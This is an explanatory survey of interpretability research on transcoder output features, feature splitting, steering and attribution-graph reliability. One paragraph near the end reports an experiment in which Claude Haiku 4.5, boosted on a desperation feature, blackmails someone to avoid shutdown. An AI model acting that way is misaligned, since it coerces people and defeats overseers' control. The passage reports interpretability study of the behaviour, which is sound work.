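Haiku's first-layer features for the "=" sign are an even earlier example. They directly promote simple numbers, but they respond to the sign itself, so they can't compute that 36 + 59 is 95. Lindsey and colleagues note that many other features in arithmetic prompts also make numbers in general more likely.

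As with the direct edge from "Texas" to "Austin", the original model may still compute intermediate steps that the graph doesn't show. Suppose an "=" feature raises the logit of "10" by 0.1 through its contribution to the first layer and by 0.9 through its contributions to the last three. The graph would show a single edge of 1.0 from the first layer to the output, although most of the effect arises near the end. Separate transcoders for each layer might show the same computation as a small direct effect and a chain of later features ending in an output feature. Long edges can also occur with separate transcoders, because the residual stream carries early contributions to the end, but Lindsey and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders make them much more prominent.

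## Why one word has many output features

How researchers train a transcoder affects both how many output features they find and how long the paths between them are. They may find several features for one word, although a label such as "say Austin" suggests that the model has only one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say during" feature that was active on all of them. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features in larger cross-layer transcoders seemed to be less general than those in smaller ones.

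Each feature might represent a different kind of context for the word. For example, one could be active in histories of wars and another in descriptions of surgery.

### Splitting and absorption

The "during" result is an example of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary (the full set of features a transcoder or autoencoder has learned) has several narrow features in place of a broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature, which can split into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

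In a related problem, feature absorption, the broad feature survives but no longer covers every case. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names. If another feature specialises in "Lily", training tends to turn the broad feature into one for female names except "Lily".

Both problems can arise because training penalises active features. In the transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, the penalty for each feature levels off as its activation grows, so the total is close to a count of the strongly active features. In an invented example, a model is about to produce "during" at 100 places: 30 in texts about wars, 40 in texts about surgery and 30 in other texts. The MLP output contains a direction that promotes "during" at all 100 places, and it also contains a direction for the topic in the war and surgery texts. The table compares three dictionaries that reproduce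 these outputs equally well.

| Dictionary | Active features per place: war | Surgery | Other | Total over 100 places | Places where the general feature is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General "say during", plus "war" and "surgery" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 170 | 100 |
| "War" replaced by "say during in a war" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 140 | 70 |
| "Surgery" replaced in the same way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 30 |

The last dictionary has the lowest penalty, but its general feature is active only when no narrower one applies. If the dictionary had room for more contexts, the general feature could disappear. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

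This could explain why features became less general as the transcoders grew. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar trend for absorption. In one comparison of many dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 35% and increased with dictionary size and sparsity.

Researchers could distinguish splitting from absorption in the "during" test by counting the prompts on which each feature is active. With absorption, one feature should be active on most of the prompts, with gaps where a narrower feature is active instead.

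### One mechanism or several?

Haiku may have many context-specific routes to the word "during", each with its own late computation, or it may have one mechanism that the transcoder represents with many features. Either would explain why researchers found no feature that is active on all twelve prompts. Both also fit the trend with dictionary size, because a small dictionary can merge routes that are separate in the model, and a large one can split a single route.

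Features can also score well in training without reflecting the structure of the data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an artificial dataset on which 1,000 randomly constructed features score better on reconstruction and sparsity together than the best possible pair of features. A LessWrong post, *do sparse autoencoders find true features*, similarly argues that splitting taken to its limit would discard all the structure in the data. Reaching that limit would take exponentially many features, so according to the post, the training objective can still be useful at practical sizes.

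Different routes can share an output feature. For example, the "say DAG" feature is active before the end of a fictional acronym and before the end of the Dutch word for Sunday. Similarly, "say a number ending in 5" features collect input from several lookup features. "During" may differ because it is common in so many kinds of text that a large dictionary can reduce the penalty by splitting it into several features.

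One way to investigate is to keep enlarging the dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) did this for small networks trained on a task where the number of meaningful features has a known limit, using dictionaries from half to 16 times the size of the network's hidden layer. The number of features levelled off with a suitable sparsity penalty but kept growing with a very weak one, growth that the paper attributes to splitting. If the number of "say during" features also levelled off, that would be evidence for a limited set of real routes to the word.

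Researchers could also compare what activates each feature. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a fixed weight between two features at the same token position:

V = (Σ d) · e

where the sum covers the decoder vectors that the earlier feature contributes before the later feature's layer, and e is the later feature's encoder vector. If the "say during" features had strong connections to different earlier features, they would look like separate routes.

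The difficulty is that some large weights connect features that are never active together. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model, many had no clear relation to games. They therefore adjusted each weight for how active the earlier feature tends to be when the later one is active:

adjusted weight = V × E[a₁a₂] / E[a₂]

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the earlier and later features, and E is the average over many tokens. A weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A weight of 0.5 becomes 2 if the earlier feature's weighted average activation is 4. After this adjustment, more of the connections made sense. They included a second "say a game name" feature, so even one dictionary can have several features with the same label that are connected to each other. The adjusted weights depend heavily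 on which features occur together, though, and they handle inhibition poorly.

Researchers could test more directly whether the twelve prompts share a mechanism by removing a component that contributes to "during" on one of them. If the word became less likely on all twelve, the prompts would share at least part of a mechanism. If it became less likely only on prompts with a similar context, separate mechanisms would be more plausible.

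Looking for a shared component in the features' decoder vectors is less informative. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that a feature can often be approximated as a mixture of a few more basic "meta-latents", so a "say during in a war" feature might separate into "during" and "war". But the decoder vectors of any features that directly promote "during" must partly overlap with that token's unembedding vector, even if the model computes the features separately.

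### From one token to a concept

Some output features are broader than others. "Say DAG" promotes one token, while "say a capital" promotes a class of words. Features for a meaning in a particular language, such as "say large" in French, fall between these two. The broadest features can promote a word and also influence outputs that don't contain it.

The October 2025 edition of *Circuits Updates* describes a "say smile" feature of this kind, which researchers at Anthropic found in a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 using an autoencoder trained on a middle layer. In ordinary text, the feature is active on tokens that often come before "smile". It is also active in SVG, a format that describes pictures as code, and just before the mouth in a face made of typed characters. The researchers removed any comments that might have named the parts of the drawings.

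They then gave the model the code for a smiley face and asked for a picture in a similar style. When they steered negatively on the "say smile" feature, the model drew a frown. At about half that strength, it drew a straight mouth. The code for a mouth is mostly the coordinates of a curve, so steering the feature changed those numbers without the word "smile" appearing anywhere. Steering positively on a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

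The researchers present these results as informal observations, and they don't know what activates the features. But the drawings suggest that a feature can pass the logit test for a single word and still represent something broader than that word. This makes more sense for a feature in a middle layer, because later layers can turn the same concept into a word or a curve, depending on the text.

A feature can therefore be general in the range of contexts that activate it, the range of outputs it affects, or both. Haiku's "during" features activate in a narrow range of contexts. "Say DAG" affects a narrow range of outputs but activates in unrelated contexts, while "say smile" has a broad range of both contexts and outputs.

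### Grouping by hand

Researchers can make up for splitting by combining related features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the logits, or have similar connections in the graph, depending on the mechanism they want to explain. They generally want the features in a group to promote each other and to affect later features in the same direction.

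They then need a single edge between each pair of groups. For a source group S and a target group T, they use a weighted average:

edge(S→T) = Σ eₜ Aₜ / Σ eₜ, with t running over the features in T

Here Aₜ is the share of feature t's input that comes from S, and eₜ is the share that comes from outside its own group. Suppose T has two features. One gets 90% of its input from outside T, including 40% from S, and the other gets 30% from outside, including 20% from S. The edge from S to T is then (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.35, compared with a simple average of 0.30. The formula gives less weight to features that get most of their input from their own group, because that input is weaker evidence of what activated the group.

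Grouping makes a graph easier to follow, but it hides differences between prompts. A "say during" group would contain different features on different prompts. If two diagrams have the same label in the same place, the model may still have used different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises.

### Grouping with probe prompts

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) develops the method behind Birardi's analysis of the Dallas graph. The method replaces manual grouping with fixed rules and has four steps.

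1. Build an attribution graph for a prompt and keep the features that account for 95% of the influence.
2. Have a language model list the main concepts in the prompt and write four or five short "probe" prompts about them.
3. Measure where each feature is active in every probe.
4. Assign each feature a role and a name, and group those that match in both.

A feature can have one of four roles: responding to a specific word, responding to a concept, being active diffusely across the prompt, or being a "say X" feature. A "say X" feature must be in layer 7 or later of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers and be most active on function words, such as "is" and "the". Its highest activation on a function word must exceed its highest on a content word by at least half of its overall maximum, and the confidence score for the function-word pattern must be at least 0.90.

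The program then finds X by searching for the nearest content word up to seven tokens away, forwards from "is" or "the" and backwards from "of". It named the "say capital" feature in Gemma this way, although the feature is active on words such as "is" and "the".

This rule can't label a feature "say during". "During" is on the program's list of 87 function words, so the search would skip it and name the feature after a nearby content word. The rule also relies on the firing test alone, so a late feature that is active before "Austin" but lowers its logit could get the label "say Austin".

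Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to swap one answer for another. They suppressed the groups for one entity, such as Indiana and its capital, and amplified the groups for another, such as Minnesota. They counted a swap as successful if the continuation contained the first token of the new answer. As controls, they used random features from the same layers and the most influential features in the graph, regardless of their labels.

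| Question type | Pairs tested | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels clearly pick out features that matter for the answers, but the success rates come from a generous procedure. For each pair, the researchers counted the best result from up to seven combinations of groups and tried other strengths when the default failed. When they used all the groups at the default strength, success fell to about 31% for capitals and 6% for authors. The swaps also combine content features with output features, so they can't show whether the program was right to separate "Austin"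 from "say Austin".

On the Dallas graph, the program placed 458 features in eight groups, while a human annotator had placed 21 in five. Birardi and Paulo used each set of groups to try to change the answers for the other 49 states to "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the program's groups and 38 with the human's, so most of the additional features contributed little to this test.

### Other automatic methods

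*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) presents a method in which a language model describes each feature and the descriptions are then grouped. The model is given the tokens a feature promotes and suppresses, as well as the texts that activate it. The instructions distinguish "say X" from "X" and require consistent evidence for the label "say". For 97 of 100 questions about the capitals of states and countries, the method found a group for the intermediate place, such as "Texas".

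Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model was given a group's description and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to the group. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups of roughly the same size as the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. This test favours the automatic method, which forms its groups from such descriptions. When the model instead had to identify texts that activate the group, it scored 82% for both. The automatic method's instructions also forbid "say" groups for prepositions, so it would miss "say during" too.

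*ADAG* (2026) groups features by their connections. For each pair of features, it scores how similar their inputs are and how similar their effects on the output are, sets any negative score to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72. If the features have similar inputs but opposite effects, the result is 0. ADAG would therefore tend to separate a feature that promotes "Austin" from one that suppresses it, even if both are active at the same places.

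### How the dictionary changes the graph

The type of transcoder matters as well as its size. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) describes "pass-through" features, which have nearly the same meaning from one layer to the next. The seven Copenhagen features that a cross-layer transcoder collapsed into layer 1 fit this description. Ameisen and colleagues compare graphs for a similar question, where the average path from the prompt to the output has 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one.

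The cross-layer graph is shorter, so it is easier to read and one missing feature is less likely to break a long chain. But it can hide part of the computation. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other through later layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves it out. The number of "say X" features in a graph could also depend on the method, since a per-layer method might count a lasting signal to say X once in each layer.

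Neurons provide a reference point that doesn't depend on training a dictionary. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 open-source transcoders for features that match single neurons. They counted a feature as a match if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

Such features made up a small part of most dictionaries but were active much more often than other features. In the late layers of Gemma models, their share of the dictionary rose from 5.9% at 1 billion parameters to 37.1% at 27 billion, while their share of feature activations rose from 57.9% to 82.8%. They were rare in early layers. In the last third of the layers, where most output features are, they made up 38% of the nodes in attribution graphs for one transcoder and at least 40% for the others.

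Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. The table shows how many features from one run had a close match in the other, for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

| Features in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Match a neuron | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

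The largest dictionary had about 30 times as many features as the smallest, but only a little over twice as many stable features, meaning ones that appeared in both runs. Its 22,000 stable features are close to the number of units in the layer, which is 20,480 if each neuron's positive and negative activations count separately. Many of the unstable features may reflect arbitrary choices made in training. But each run might also find a different sample from a large set of real features, so instability alone doesn't prove that a feature is artificial.

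Researchers could test the "during" result further by running the twelve prompts and recording which late neurons promote "during". If the same few neurons did so every time, the transcoder would probably have split one shared mechanism into several features. If the neurons differed by context, the model itself would have several mechanisms for promoting the word. In Gemma 3 4B, features that matched a neuron were typically active only about a third as often as the neuron, so a feature can be narrower than the neuron it matches. Some of that narrowing may be useful, because a neuron's weaker activations are often on unrelated text.

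The findings may not carry over to Haiku. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw no splitting or absorption in their transcoders by default, though some training changes could produce it. They mainly studied per-layer transcoders, while the "during" test used cross-layer ones. In a preliminary look at two open cross-layer transcoders, they found that features relying more on cross-layer connections were less similar to any neuron.

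Individual neurons can also be the wrong unit of analysis. On a prompt that asked for the translation of the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B had no single neuron for the colour in layer 22, but activated three neurons that also respond to unrelated things. The transcoder's features combined two to four neurons each, and some were active only for red. Transcoder features were also much better than neurons at detecting particular two-word phrases. For 76% of 1,500 phrases, the chosen transcoder feature was active on the phrase in the text that activated it most, while the same was true of almost none of the chosen neurons. A context-specific "say during" feature could likewise correspond to a combination of neurons, even if no neuron is specific to that context.

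## Whether output features control what the model says

If a feature makes a model say "green", boosting it should make the word appear in the model's text, and inhibiting it should stop the model from saying the word where it otherwise would. A list of the tokens a feature promotes isn't enough to test this, because it shows only the direct effect on the logits and leaves out what later layers do. Researchers therefore alter features and look at what the model writes. The results vary widely, even between features with almost identical lists.

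### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) tries to explain why steering with autoencoder features often fails. Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Arad and colleagues suspected that this often picks features that detect a word instead of producing it, so they defined a score for each role. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most, according to the logit lens.

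The input score measures how often the feature is active on those same tokens. The researchers collect up to 100 texts in which the feature is strongly active and find the token in each text where its activation peaks. The score is the share of these peak tokens that are also on the list of promoted tokens:

input score = peak tokens on the list / all peak tokens

For example, a feature in layer 8 promotes variants of "primary" and activates mostly on the word "primary" itself. Its input score is 0.82, consistent with 37 matches out of 45.

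For the output score, the researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and boost the feature by ten times the activation of the strongest feature present. They then find the token on the list that the model ranks highest. If r is that token's rank, p is its probability and N is the size of the vocabulary, then

P = (1 − r / N) × p

output score = P with the boost − P without it

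Suppose a vocabulary has 250,000 tokens, and the highest-ranked word for hair starts in 5,000th place with a probability of 0.001%. The boost moves that word to first place and raises its probability to 81%. P rises from about 0.00001 to about 0.81, so the output score is 0.81. A real "hair" feature in layer 22 has this output score and an input score of 0. The "primary" feature has an output score of only 0.000005.

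The rank makes little difference, since the formula would reduce the probability of even a 1,000th-place token by only 0.4%. The output score is therefore close to the probability of a single token after a very strong push.

Boosting the two features had different effects when the model continued the words "She saw a". With a suitable boost to the "hair" feature, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. With too large a boost, it only repeated "hair". Small and medium boosts to the "primary" feature had no visible effect, and a large one made the model repeat "school", as if the word "primary" had come just before.

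Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which probably contributes to the high input scores in early layers.

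Few features scored high on both measures. Those that did often produced a word that commonly goes with the feature's word instead of the word itself. For instance, boosting a "contact" feature in layer 18 filled the text with "lenses", which was further down the feature's list.

### How much selection helps

To test whether the output score predicts successful steering, Arad and colleagues had the models write up to 20 tokens after each of 50 neutral openings. They counted how many of these tokens were on the steered feature's list. The average was about 0.5–0.6 per text for all features, and 1.1–1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random did not significantly change the average.

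Depth explains part of the gain. Features from roughly the last 40% of the layers averaged about 0.8 without selection by output score and 1.1–1.4 with it, so the score adds information beyond the layer number.

The test is partly circular, because the same list of tokens determines both the output score and the measure of success. AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this problem. A language model gives each steered answer three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for including a given concept, being fluent and following the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

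Wu and colleagues found that autoencoder features did much worse than simpler methods. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The table compares their results with some of the originals.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a direction for each concept from labelled data | 0.630 | 0.401 |
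| Autoencoder features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, repeat without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features, repeat with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The score in the final row is about three times the original result, but selection accounts for only some of the difference. It raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The repeat already scored higher than the original before selection, perhaps because it used different instructions or because ratings from a language model are unstable. Each feature in the benchmark also belongs to one concept, so discarding a feature removes its concept from the average, while the other methods were scored on the difficult concepts too.

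In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got a similar improvement mainly by changing the labels. They labelled features with the tags that people had given their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For example, a feature could get the label "baseball" if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely reached that share in other posts. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, steering with these features came close to LoRA's score, though prompting still worked better.

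Jørgensen and Hansen required features to have an output score of at least 0.001, but dropping this requirement made only a modest difference. This surprised them, because the rest of their procedure uses only information about when a feature is active. Their result weakens Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activations are a poor guide to which features will steer well. A possible explanation is that forum tags pick out features for broad topics, and that the effects of these features on the output match their activating texts more often than the effects of single-word features do.

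One of these features was for alcohol. When the researchers boosted it and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking. Boosting the feature added a topic to the answer, which is a broader effect than promoting one token. The researchers couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same procedure, so the result may depend on the model or its autoencoders. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for research than in products.

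### Steering at different depths

Features in late layers have the highest output scores, but they aren't always the easiest to steer with. In informal tests, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found that steering worked best in the middle layers and that steering in later layers had little influence on the output.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) chose features related to refusing harmful requests and discarded those that failed a version of the output-score test. For each remaining feature, they looked for the smallest steering coefficient, up to 20, that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The table gives the share of features that never produced that increase.

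| Model | Layer | Depth | Target not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 77% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 85% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 48% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 86% | 46% |

These results can be consistent with high output scores in late layers. A refusal takes at least a sentence and depends on how the model interprets the request, and a late feature has few layers left in which to affect that interpretation. A "hair" feature only has to make one token more likely. Khan and colleagues also used the same range of coefficients at every depth. The residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, so a given coefficient changes it proportionally less in late layers.

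Features whose decoder vectors had many close neighbours tended to need smaller coefficients. The rank correlation between neighbour density and the coefficient was as strong as −0.55. Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing one feature partly pushes its neighbours too. If two decoder vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding 5 units of one also adds 3 units along the other.

Split features complicate steering experiments. If a dictionary has several similar "say during" features, boosting one may work partly because it moves the residual stream in the direction of the others. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing only the features most strongly associated with a behaviour was suboptimal, and that including split features could improve the selection.

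### Two "green" features

Boosting a feature shows what it can make a model say, but researchers have to inhibit the feature on a particular prompt to find out whether the model relies on it for that answer. In the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner ran this test on features that seemed interchangeable.

When asked for the colour of grass, a model answered "Green". Two transcoder features, A and B, were active on the same prompt token in similar middle layers. Both promoted almost only words for green and were most active in code about that colour. Inhibiting B changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting A did not change it.

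The researchers then looked at each feature's downstream features, the later features it most affects. Feature A was connected to features for hex codes, which represent colours as strings of digits and letters in web pages and other code. Feature B was connected to features for naming colours in several languages, including a "say green" feature. This suggested that A would matter if the model had to give green as a code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

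Feature A therefore affects what the model says about green, but in a different kind of answer. Its list of promoted tokens was misleading because A works mainly through later features. Both A and B would pass the logit test for "say green", although a feature after B fits that label best.

Goel and colleagues next tested whether downstream features help in other cases. They collected 10 groups of three to five features that looked alike but of which only one changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be the one that worked, and varied the evidence it could see. To cancel out any effect of the order in which the features appeared, they put the right one in each position twice. They scored the results as

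normalised rank = (rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 means that the model always put the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Evidence about each feature | Normalised rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

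In a group of five, these scores correspond to an average rank of 2.8 with activating texts alone and 2.4 with all the evidence, compared with 3 for guessing. Downstream features helped more than promoted tokens did, but the ranking remained unreliable. The features in each group had similar promoted tokens, so those tokens could do little to distinguish them, and the test doesn't measure how useful promoted tokens are for features in general. Ten groups is also a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

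The same approach helped with a more serious behaviour, blackmail. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, but it normally refuses. Goel and colleagues boosted several features related to desperation. Only one made the model commit blackmail, and it was also the only one whose downstream features suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

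### Interference between weights

A list of a feature's largest virtual weights, the fixed weights V that connect it to later features, can be a misleading guide to its downstream features because a virtual weight can be large by accident. A residual stream with 4,000 entries has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to each other, while a large transcoder has millions of features. Many features must therefore overlap even if they are unrelated. Ameisen and colleagues call the resulting connections interference.

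Interference explains why many of the strongest connections of the "say a game name" feature had no clear relation to games. To see how common this is, the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. A significant share of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, showed that some of these weights make a model's predictions worse. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters that could complete words such as "ACETYLCHOLINE". To finish this word, the model must predict "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. The model still completes the word correctly because other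 contributions outweigh this one.

Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight changes the output, which they call its effectiveness, and how much the loss would increase without it, which they call its helpfulness. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights increased the loss by about 0.01. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. A weight's size did not predict either measure well.

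Interference can also mislead researchers who rely on a feature's top unembeds, since these lists rank tokens by the feature's virtual weights to the logits. One feature in the tiny model responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script. Another responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights are to pieces of Chinese characters, as expected. Researchers couldn't tell from the weights alone which list is misleading.

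Goel and colleagues ranked downstream features by the adjusted weight that Ameisen and colleagues use to reduce interference, called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the earlier and later features. A simpler version, expected residual attribution (ERA), multiplies V by the earlier feature's average activation, counting only tokens where the later feature is active. Weak activations often have no clear meaning, so the researchers prefer TWERA, which gives more weight to tokens where the later feature is strongly active.

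Suppose that, in a text of ten tokens, a "say green" feature has an activation of 8 on one token, 2 on another and 0 on the rest. Two earlier features each have a virtual weight of 0.5 to it and an activation of 3 on a single token. The first is active on the token where "say green" is at 8, and the second on the token where it is at 2. Both have an ERA of 0.5 × 3 / 10 = 0.15, but the first has a TWERA of 0.5 × 2.4 / 1 = 1.2 and the second has a TWERA of 0.5 × 0.6 / 1 = 0.3.

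TWERA's weaknesses follow from how it is calculated:

- It can rank a tiny virtual weight highly if the two features are often strongly active together. Some of these connections may reflect topics that tend to occur together, with little causal effect.
- If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, TWERA is zero however strong the inhibition is.
- It covers only the path through the residual stream at one token position. A feature at "Dallas" that affects "say Austin" at a later word does so through attention, which TWERA leaves out.

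Turner and colleagues regard TWERA as an approximate measure of effectiveness that assumes a large effect on a later feature eventually reaches the output. They describe their own measure as an improvement, but it doesn't scale well to frontier models.

### How well graphs predict the effects of interventions

An attribution graph avoids much of this interference because it includes only features active on one prompt. That does not guarantee that it predicts what happens when researchers alter those features.

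A transcoder that reproduces a model's outputs may still use a different mechanism. In an example from a 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, two neurons compute the absolute value of a number exactly, but a transcoder can match their output in another way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs is only a behavioural test, since it can't distinguish between mechanisms that always produce the same output. Interventions provide stronger evidence because researchers measure their effects in the original model.

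To predict these effects, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence along all paths. They ignore the signs of the edges and scale the inputs to every node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers direct edges, A² covers paths with two edges, and so on. For example, suppose "Texas" provides 10% of the input to the "Austin" logit directly. It also provides 50% of the input to "say Austin", which provides 40% of the input to the logit. The influence of "Texas" is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, three times its direct share.

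Influence predicted changes in the output better than direct edges did, and it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of one feature on another. But influence has no sign, so a late feature that lowers the "Austin" logit could have as much influence as one that raises it. The researchers therefore compared influence only with the size of each effect, and the correlation doesn't show how often a graph correctly shows whether one feature promotes or suppresses another.

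The researchers also made the same small changes to the local replacement model and the original model, and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, where 0 is a perfect match. As the differences built up over later layers, the direction of the response gradually became less accurate, and errors in its size could become extreme, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size errors arise because the local replacement model doesn't recalculate the rescaling factors.

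A late output feature has few layers after it in which such errors can build up, so a graph should predict its effect on the logits more accurately than that of an early selecting feature. Interventions on early features have often worked as expected, but these tests are fairly coarse. Researchers typically change a whole group of features, check the direction of the effects and use the range of layers that gives the largest effect. The graph and the intervention also agree almost automatically on direct edges, so effects further along a path are more informative.

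An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on some prompts, removing essentially all of the most active transcoder features left the model's output unchanged. The paper attributes this at least partly to information in the error term, which the intervention didn't change.

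Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out a step that the model needs. A LessWrong post, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, describes a two-layer toy model that checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results. The transcoder learned a lookup table in the first layer that reproduced every output with no active features in the second, even though disabling the second-layer neuron would break the toy model. The post argues that training encourages this because an early feature that is already active can contribute to later layers with little added sparsity penalty.

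Something similar may happen in real models. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B made with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the positive contribution to the top logit came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions were spread fairly evenly across the model's layers. This is indirect evidence, since nobody knows the true circuits. One commenter on the post argued that such differences matter only if they lead to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on inputs outside its training data.

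Steering can't always locate the missing step, because changing a cross-layer feature can alter the model's MLP outputs in many layers at once. If the model then says a different word, the experiment shows that those changes control the word, but not which layer produces it.
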